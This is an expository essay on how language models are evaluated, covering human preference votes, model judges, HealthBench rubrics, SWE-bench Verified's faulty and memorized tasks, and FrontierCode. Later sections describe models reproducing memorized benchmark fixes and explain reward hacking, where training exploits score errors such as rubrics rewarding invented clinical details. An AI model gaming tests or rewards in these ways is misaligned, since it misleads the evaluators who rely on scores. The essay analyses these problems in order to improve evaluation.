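People can reach different verdicts on the same answers if they take longer to check them. Chiang and colleagues had two Berkeley graduate students rejudge a sample of Arena comparisons, spending three to five minutes on each and checking the facts. Arena's visitors had preferred GPT-4 Turbo to a small Llama 2 model 81.2% of the time, while the students preferred it 89.4% and 86.9% of the time. On Arena's rating scale, GPT-4 Turbo's lead would be about 250 points based on the visitors' votes and 330 to 370 based on the students'.

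The students agreed with visitors in 73% to 83% of comparisons and with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and so has an interest in the result, disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it checked. Disagreement is probably more common when two models are closer in quality than the ones the students compared.

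Presentation also influences professionals. In GDPval, Claude did particularly well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. Telling GPT-5 to check its work and formatting raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Layout is part of the quality of a finished report, but we cannot tell from an overall preference whether a report won because it was correct or because it looked better.

Separate scores can show whether visually attractive work also meets other grading criteria. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on long office projects and found that GPT-5.6 Sol produced the most visually attractive files but scored only 42% on a list of grading criteria, compared with 56% for Claude Fable 5.

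Neither Arena nor GDPval measures whether the work later proves useful. A financial forecast may impress an Arena visitor, pass an hour of expert review and still lead a company to order too much stock. In the customer service tests, a program could check the database immediately and find failures that customers had missed. It may take months to learn whether a forecast or a contract was any good, and by then newer models will probably have replaced the one that wrote it.

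## Rubrics and model judges

Each comparison in GDPval takes a professional over an hour, which is too slow for developers who want to test every new version of a model. Many of them instead use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. A model judge commonly either picks the better of two answers to the same request or scores a single answer, usually against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

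### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether a model judge could stand in for people. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 requests in areas such as writing, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the requests. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. For the first answer to each request, they agreed this often:

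| | All votes | Only votes that picked a winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. But the widely cited figure of over 80% leaves out about a third of the votes, because either the person or GPT-4 had not picked a winner. Agreement rose from about 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, so many of the comparisons were easy. A developer who compares two versions of the same model should probably expect agreement closer to 70%.

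The researchers also tested the judges for biases. To measure the effect of answer order, they had GPT-3.5 answer each request twice, which produced pairs of similar quality, and showed every pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude v1 for 24%. Inconsistent judges mostly picked whichever answer came first. One remedy is to run both orders and count a tie when the verdicts differ.

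To test for length bias, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list before the original. This made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-4 judged the longer version better in 2 of the 23 cases, while GPT-3.5 and Claude each did so in 21.

The evidence that judges favor their own answers was weaker. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude's was 25% higher with Claude as the judge. But both judges also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to settle the question.

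GPT-4 was also easily misled by wrong answers to mathematics problems, even an elementary one that it could solve on its own. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. When the researchers had it solve each problem separately and then showed it that solution as a reference, the number fell to 3.

### How HealthBench awards points

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries, and physicians wrote the more than 48,000 criteria. The UK government's testing team hosts a version of the benchmark. The documentation for that version, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, illustrates the scoring with the example of a woman who has diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar.

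| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Explains why people need insulin | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor safety | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends asking a clinician about doses | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 |

The judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is then

score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

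An answer that meets the first four criteria and neither of the last two scores 22/22. If it also invents a clinical detail, it scores 14/22 (64%), still higher than the 12/22 (55%) for an accurate answer that meets only the first two criteria. Someone who thinks an invented medical fact should disqualify an answer would rank these two in the opposite order.

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge and compared its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the same answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. But *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians were split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases in this check, and on 30% of the cases about whether a model should have asked for more information.

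The check also covers only 34 general criteria, not the thousands that physicians wrote for single conversations. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B agreed with physicians on the 34 criteria slightly better than the physicians agreed with one another. But when it judged the full benchmark, it scored one of OpenAI's open models 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as the judge, because it was more lenient on the criteria for single conversations. Another judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored the same model 16.3 points higher. HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same judge.

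Physicians can give the same answer quite different scores, even with the same rubric. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians graded the same answers for each case. They agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, and their total scores for a case differed by 23.5 points on average. Such differences partly cancel out over thousands of conversations, but a score for a single conversation is very imprecise.

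OpenAI has published these scores for its own models. The hard version uses 1,000 of the most difficult conversations.

| Model | HealthBench | Hard version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 67.2% | 46.2% |

In December 2025, Inspect Evals used 250 conversations, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and measured 50.2% for GPT-5.1, 44.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 41.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the same setup, o3 scored 50.5%, over 9 points below OpenAI's figure, so the new scores do not show that GPT-5.1 is worse than GPT-5. Neither OpenAI's scores nor these include the strongest models of late 2026.

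Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 13%. About 39% of the criteria reward completeness, and a busy doctor probably writes a shorter reply than a chatbot, so the physicians' score doesn't show that they knew less medicine than GPT-4o.

### How much the judge matters

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether a rubric makes a model judge reliable. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) kept the rubric fixed and varied the judge. The test used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. A strong model had extracted each question and its rubric from the exam papers, including any official answer. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations graded all the answers three times.

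Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between the judges explained only 0.2%. More reasoning by Luna when answering raised its scores by as much as 14 points, but more reasoning by a judge changed the average score it gave by at most 0.6 points. Stronger, more expensive judges gave almost the same scores as weaker, cheaper ones. Lin also found no sign of two of the biases from 2023. Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's but scored within a point of them on average, and neither model clearly favored its own answers.

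Lin removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions to find out which parts mattered. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers, was 0.88 with the full rubric and 0.89 with the official answer but no criteria. When Lin removed the official answer as well, reliability fell to 0.63 and scores rose by 7 points. A mathematics question and a civics question were unaffected, presumably because the judges could work out the answers themselves.

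This limits what the study shows about open-ended tasks, many of which have no official answer. A criterion that names the correct dose of a drug gives the judge a similar answer to check against, but a criterion such as "addresses the fear of needles" does not. On the essay questions, the judges scored all six writers within 4 points of one another, with or without a detailed rubric. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. No person graded the answers, so the study shows that the judges were consistent but not that a human examiner would have given the same marks.

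Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a much less reliable judge. They first trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdicts on HealthBench from the text of each criterion, without the conversation or the answer. It scored above 0.5, and in some cases above 0.8, on standard measures of accuracy adjusted for the unequal numbers of passes and failures. This does not prove that the judge ignored the answers. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria, because most answers will recommend seeing a doctor and few will name a particular dose.

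The researchers also tested whether the judge changed its verdict when it should. In one experiment, they kept the criterion the same and supplied two answers, one written to satisfy it and one written to violate it. The judge's verdicts differed in the expected way for only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the other experiment, they kept the answer the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed correctly in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

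These rates are very low, but they all come from one judge, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model wrote the reversed answers and criteria. Bagaria and colleagues checked the quality of both, but acknowledge that faulty answers and ambiguous criteria may explain some of the failures.

The two studies are compatible if a judge needs a certain minimum ability and gains little beyond it. Lin's cheapest judge was far more capable than Qwen2.5-7B, and Lin did not test how weak a judge could be. Lin's judges passed a simple version of the reversal test, giving blank answer sheets zero every time and official answers 99% of the marks on average. But a fluent answer that violates one criterion is much harder to recognize than a blank sheet, and nobody has yet shown that the judges of 2026 would pass that harder test.

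### Judges that make the same mistakes

Lin found that adding more judges hardly improved reliability. Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, on human ratings from seven benchmarks. On criteria with ordered levels, such as essay grades, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human raters. On the errors that Jev was most confident about, the language models repeated its wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors could come from conventions that the raters followed but that were missing from the rubric.

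Voting among judges is less useful when they make the same errors. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) studied panels of 5 to 17 judges on five benchmarks and found that the majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. The figure was 34% for Chatbot Arena, where "wrong" means that the panel disagreed with a visitor's vote, which may itself be mistaken. On MMLU, where the correct answers are known, a panel of 17 judges was still wrong 23% of the time.

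### When the rubric does not determine a winner

A judge can also pick a winner when the rubric does not determine one. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions: whether the rubric determines a winner, whether the judge applies it correctly, and whether the people concerned agree with the result.

In their example, someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four criteria but does not specify how much each one counts, so both of these weightings are allowed:

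| Criterion | Met by | First weighting | Second weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names two travel options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Total for A** | | **0.70** | **0.30** |
| **Total for B** | | **0.30** | **0.70** |

A wins under the first weighting and B under the second, so the rubric does not determine a winner. In general, let xₖ be 1 if only A meets criterion k, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they are equal. The rubric determines that A wins only if

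Σₖ wₖ · xₖ > 0 for every permitted weighting w

If any positive weights are allowed, answer A scores higher than answer B under all of them only if A is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. HealthBench avoids this requirement by giving each criterion a fixed number of points, so there is only one weighting. Which answer scores higher then depends on the points the physicians chose.

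Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to test whether judges recognize undetermined cases. It has 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as comparing 66 with 11, and five criteria, including correctness and brevity. One answer is clearly better in 2,566 pairs, and the two are equal in 289. In the other 1,345, each answer is better on at least one criterion. The researchers told the judges which answer had met each criterion, so the judges didn't have to assess that themselves. They also told the judges not to weight or prioritize the criteria or use a majority vote, and to report any conflict between criteria as undetermined.

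Six open models, running without reasoning, got every clear and every equal case right. But five of them also named a winner in between 9% and 26% of the undetermined cases, and GLM-4-9B did so in 81%. When the test was repeated with the labels of the two answers swapped, a model picked the same answer both times in 577 cases. That answer was always the one that met more criteria, even though the instructions had banned this majority rule.

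Reasoning before answering nearly eliminated these errors, with three models naming an unsupported winner in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. Results were worse when judges had to read the answers and assess the criteria themselves. With the rule stated, Qwen3-8B named a winner in 84 of 400 judgments on undetermined pairs and the larger Qwen3.8-27B in 31, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol never did. Without the rule or any instruction on how to resolve conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it stated no assumption about which criteria mattered more. Naming a winner is reasonable if the judge states such an assumption, because a reader can then reject it. Otherwise, the reader cannot tell that the verdict depends on a choice the rubric left open.

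Model judges can also follow the rule and still reach a verdict that people's scores would not support. Pan and colleagues tested judges on 23 pairs of chatbot answers for which four people agreed that each answer was better in some respects. When told the rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and three smaller models did so more often. Every winner was consistent with the judge's own scores for the criteria, but those scores differed from the people's.

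The same thing happens when people score the criteria for one another. Pan and colleagues removed the model judge and had a program apply the rule to human scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The result contradicted a person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when the program used that person's own scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average scores of three other people. So even when a rubric determines a winner and a judge applies it perfectly, the result may not match what a particular user wants.

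Narrowing the range of permitted weights can produce a winner more often. Pan and colleagues tried this on a set of human ratings with four criteria, allowing each criterion between 20% and 40% of the total weight. An answer that is better on three criteria and worse on one always wins under these limits, because the three criteria have at least 60% of the weight. An answer that is better on two, worse on one and equal on the fourth may not win, since two criteria at 20% only match one at 40%. The new limits raised the share of comparisons with a determined winner from 78.0% to 80.5%. The result contradicted people's preference in 3.9% of the newly decided comparisons where they had one, compared with 0.9% when one answer was at least as good on every criterion.

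## How the choice of test steers research

A popular benchmark can decide which lines of research succeed. When every group reports a score on the same test, their methods are easy to compare. Reviewers and funders then favor the methods that score best, and researchers put their time into raising the score. This works well as long as a better score means a better system, which may not be true if the test leaves out something users need.

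### From government competitions to leaderboards

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* traces shared tests to a funding problem. In 1966 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Researchers kept making promises like this and failing to keep them, and DARPA, the US defense research agency that funded much of the work, needed a way to tell whether they were making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, in which everyone works on the same narrowly defined problem with the same training data and the same held-out test.

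Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Charles Wayne with restarting funding in the mid-1980s by emphasizing evaluation. They believe no other sort of program could have won American funding at the time. Few language papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but nearly all did ten years later. Later benchmarks such as SQuAD and GLUE, a collection of language tasks, added public leaderboards, which anyone could try to top at any time.

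Shared tests have benefits. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, point out that when the conditions are constant, differences in the results must come from the systems. Church and Hestness consider even a crude test better than a debate that the highest-paid person wins. Benchmarks have also guided research to important results. The protein structure models that earned a Nobel Prize in 2024 had done well in CASP, a prediction contest that began in 1994. Image classifiers kept their ranking on very different pictures, so competing on ImageNet seems to have led researchers to methods that were better elsewhere too.

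Some researchers complain that scores have crowded out other kinds of work. Church helped found a workshop in 1993 to make room for research based on data. It grew into one of the field's main conferences, and Church later wrote that "there is no longer much room for anything else". Church and Hestness worry that publication now depends on scores, with little interest in why a method works.

### Different tasks, different winners

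Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, tested how much a ranking depends on the choice of tasks. They took the scores of 55 models on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, which averages results over eight tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different orders for the top three or top five.

Many of the 55 models were variations on one design, so their scores were probably close and small changes could easily reorder them. The result therefore gives more reason to doubt a single winner than to doubt large differences. Even an undeserved win can have lasting effects, because once a type of model becomes fashionable, more researchers tune it and its scores improve further. Dehghani and colleagues ask how good a neglected design might have become with the same effort, which nobody can now measure.

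Researchers in fields without a standard benchmark have more freedom to choose their own tasks and settings, so they can pick ones that suit their method. Dehghani and colleagues describe this problem in recommender systems and reinforcement learning.

### What papers measure

A ranking by accuracy also leaves out what a model costs to use. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) cites Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) for the point that leaderboards omit speed, robustness and side effects on others. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, reports that its model SWE-2 scores 50.0% on a coding test and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 50.9%, but SWE-2 is 64% cheaper. Fable would rank higher on a leaderboard, although many customers would choose SWE-2.

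Hutchinson and colleagues examined 200 papers from leading language and computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 195 evaluated a model:

| Number of papers that | Language (97) | Vision (98) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tested on data from the same distribution as the training data | 78 | 97 |
| Tested on data from a different distribution | 28 | 25 |
| Reported statistical significance | 24 | 7 |
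| Reported error bars | 10 | 16 |

Few papers analyzed errors or broke results down by type of input. The count doesn't prove that leaderboards caused these omissions, but researchers competing for the top score on a fixed test have little reason to report more than the score.

These habits suit a researcher who wants to know which learning method is better. Someone who plans to use a model needs to know what will happen in a particular workplace. Hutchinson and colleagues list six assumptions that a person would have to accept before treating test accuracy as an answer to that question:

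1. Only the direct consequences of using the model matter, and not, for example, whether its developers obtained the data fairly.
2. The setting consists only of inputs and correct answers.
3. Once the model has answered, the input no longer matters.
4. Benefits and harms are numbers that can be averaged across people.
5. All errors are equally bad.
6. The test data resemble what the model will meet in use.

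Under the third assumption, a vision system that misses a pedestrian on the sidewalk does as badly as one that misses a pedestrian crossing the road. Most alternative tests drop only one or two of the six assumptions. Some robustness tests, for example, drop only the sixth.

### SWE-bench Verified

Research on coding agents is a clear recent case of a field organizing around one test and then abandoning it. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model sees the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The change passes if it satisfies hidden tests. Some of these tests failed before the original fix, and others check that nothing else has broken. Many of the tasks were faulty, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task. In August 2024 it published the best 500 as SWE-bench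 Verified.

Companies soon reported their SWE-bench Verified scores with nearly every major release. OpenAI also used the benchmark to track progress under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Then progress slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February 2026, OpenAI asked in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

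OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task's tests accepted a solution only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not requested in the report, and a further 5.1% had other faults.

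That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any among the 362 tasks OpenAI did not audit. The research group Epoch AI put the share of flawed tasks at only 5% to 10%, although it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If no model could fairly solve those 82 tasks, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time.

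GPT-5.2 still passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as scores had improved in the previous six months. The last few points were therefore little evidence of greater ability, though memorization did not necessarily cause the improvement, since earlier models may have passed some of the same tasks.

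OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI published the most striking examples, so they don't show how many of the 500 tasks each model had seen.

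The tests also accept code that a project would reject. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers of the original projects review changes written by AI agents (four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder). About half of the changes that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge into the project's main code, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. A model that passes 60% of the tasks might therefore produce a mergeable change on its first try for only about 30%. METR does not consider this a fundamental limit, because the agents, unlike a human developer, could not revise their code after a review.

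In a separate post on coding tests, OpenAI explains why tasks taken from real projects are prone to such faults. The people who wrote the reports and tests worked together, often through long discussions. They were checking one particular change, not defining what every acceptable solution must do.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark tries to measure what METR found missing. For the first version, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, recruited more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects, who spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers wrote the criteria a change must meet and marked some of them as blocking, meaning that they would refuse to merge a change that failed one. The score for a change is

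score = 0 if it fails any blocking criterion, otherwise its weighted share of all the criteria

HealthBench subtracts points for a serious error, so other strengths can make up for it, but here they can't make up for a blocking failure. The criteria cover more than whether the code works. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there would not have caught the bug. Another limits how much unrelated code the agent may touch. Language models grade qualities such as readability.

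In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was identical, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of a long warning would go there. The change failed a blocking criterion and was rejected.

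SWE-bench also rejected working code because it lacked a function called "get_annotation". A careful programmer could not have guessed that name but could have foreseen the maintainer's objection. Some cases will be less clear, and two good maintainers may disagree about what should block a change. FrontierCode also applies criteria written in advance, so no maintainer judges the change itself, whereas METR's reviewers did.

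Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Scores fell for every model:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
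| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Cognition's SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth of the eight models compared, probably because version 2.0 depends more on abilities in which Claude and GPT-6 are well ahead. Cognition doesn't seem to have tuned SWE-2 to the older version. It built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and the extra training helped just as much on the new tasks, with SWE-2 leading Kimi by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one.

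Cognition deserves credit for publishing a result unfavorable to its own product. But it sells coding agents and also wrote the test. It keeps the tasks private to prevent the contamination that ruined SWE-bench Verified, so outsiders can check very little. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info".

### Fourteen thousand benchmark papers

Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, looked beyond coding and had a language model classify 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a test for language models between January 2022 and August 2026. The table shows the share of papers with each feature, counting only papers from January to August of each year. A paper can have several features.

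| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests agents | 9.0% | 13.0% | 28.3% |
| Involves interaction | 9.5% | 15.4% | 28.2% |
| Uses model judges | 25.8% | 35.5% | 40.3% |
| Uses a fixed set of tasks | 95.7% | 95.3% | 95.0% |

Wang warns against treating static and interactive tests as "successive eras". In 2026, 89% of the papers with interactive tests also used a fixed set of tasks. τ-bench, for example, is an interactive test with a fixed set of tasks.

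Model judges have spread both among papers that test agents and among papers that don't. Wang attributes 14.0 of the 14.5 percentage points of growth in their share to changes within these two groups, so the growing number of agents to test does not fully explain the rise. Direct human judging fell from 9.8% of papers to 4.7%, but the number of papers using it rose from about 165 to 270 because the total number of papers more than tripled.

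Wang checked a sample of 100 papers and confirmed that 99 belonged in the survey, but did not measure how accurately the model had classified their features. The increases for agents, interaction and model judges would remain even if up to 5% of each year's labels were wrong. The survey is a good record of what researchers think is worth testing. But it gives every paper equal weight, so a benchmark that nobody uses counts as much as SWE-bench, which makes the survey a poor guide to which tests influence developers.

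In a quarter of the 2026 papers, language models both produced some of the test material and did some of the scoring. Most of these papers also used material from people or the real world. Wang worries that models may share blind spots, in which case more testing would not add more independent evidence. Researchers may also favor tasks that models can easily write and grade.

### When a test becomes a reward

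In the cases so far, people read the scores and decided what to work on, but in reinforcement learning the scores influence the model more directly. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Developers can use the simulated customers and rubrics from benchmarks to produce those scores, and any faults in the customers or rubrics then affect what the model learns.

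Suppose that the measured reward is

r̂ = r + b

where r is how good the attempt really was and b is the error in the score. When researchers test a finished model, random errors mostly cancel out over many tasks. Training raises r̂ by whatever means it finds, so if a certain behavior reliably produces a positive b, the model will tend to learn that behavior. Jia and Liang's reading system did something similar when it apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of every paragraph.

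The early disclosures that Jain and Sandhu found in simulated customers could cause this kind of problem. They hardly affect an agent's score, but an agent trained with these customers would receive full reward for gathering less information. If the simulated customer always volunteers an account number, the agent never needs to learn to ask for one, and it may fail with a real customer who waits to be asked.

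Better simulators cost more, and training requires many conversations. Jain and Sandhu estimate that 64 conversations for each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $1,100 with one simulator and $3,600 with another that follows its instructions only slightly more often (86.4% of the time instead of 84.5%). They did not train any agents, so it is unknown how much a poor simulator would harm them. They propose measuring this by training one agent with a faithful simulator and another with a poor one.

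Rubrics carry a similar risk. In the HealthBench example, a complete answer with an invented clinical detail outscored an accurate but incomplete one. A model trained on those scores would learn to produce answers like the first, though an answer that was both complete and accurate would score higher still.

One precaution is to look for such loopholes before a model finds them. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's tasks had to imitate a lazy or dishonest programmer and try to pass with a bad solution. They also wrote a good solution that differed from the expected one, to make sure it passed. Such a search finds only the tricks that the maintainers, or the coding agent that helped them, come up with. A model in training makes far more attempts, so it may find others.

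### What to do about it

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Bowman and Dahl, who criticized adversarial test sets, would rather improve ordinary tests. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from SWE-bench Verified and wants experts to write more tests privately. Until it had new tests of its own, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found some contamination but much less than in SWE-bench Verified. Private tests are harder to memorize, but as with FrontierCode, outsiders have to trust whoever runs them.

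Dynabench's founders preferred a test that keeps changing. FrontierCode has in effect become one, with three versions in under five months. When an old version becomes too easy to show differences between models, a new one can reveal them again. But Claude Opus 5.5's scores of 54.6% and 45.5% come from different tasks, so a long series of versions makes it hard to tell how much models have improved over the years.

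A third group wants trials with the people who will use the system, as the University of Oxford urged for medical chatbots. Even a small trial can add a lot. In METR's study, just four maintainers found that half of the passing code was not good enough, which higher model scores would not have revealed. But developers release models every few months, and few will wait for a trial each time.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* argues for something cheaper, which is to state exactly what a score is supposed to show. It borrows the idea of construct validity from psychology, where researchers ask whether an intelligence test really measures intelligence. In logical notation,

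M ∧ A → I

where M is the measured score, A the additional assumptions and I the conclusion. The score alone supports only a narrow claim, and any broader one depends on A. The paper sets out four steps, which might look like this for SWE-bench Verified:

1. **State the conclusion.** A model that scores 80% can fix 80% of the problems that users report in open-source software.
2. **List the assumptions.** The model has not seen the fixes, the tests accept good code and reject bad code, and the 12 Python projects are typical.
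3. **Look for evidence.** OpenAI's audit contradicts the first assumption, and its audit and METR's study both contradict the second. The third is doubtful for software in other languages.
4. **Narrow the conclusion.** The model passes the tests for 80% of 500 old, public problems from 12 Python projects, some of which it had seen before.

The main obstacle to this approach is that the final claim is much less exciting than the first. A company announcing a model has a strong incentive to stop at step 1, and so does a researcher whose paper depends on a high score. Stating the assumptions also does not provide evidence for them, so somebody still had to audit the tests and ask the maintainers.

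Journals and conferences could change these incentives, since they decide which papers to accept. Dehghani and colleagues provide a benchmarking checklist for reviewers. If reviewers asked for the assumptions as routinely as they now ask for comparisons with the best earlier method, a paper with a modest score and a well-supported claim would have a better chance of acceptance.
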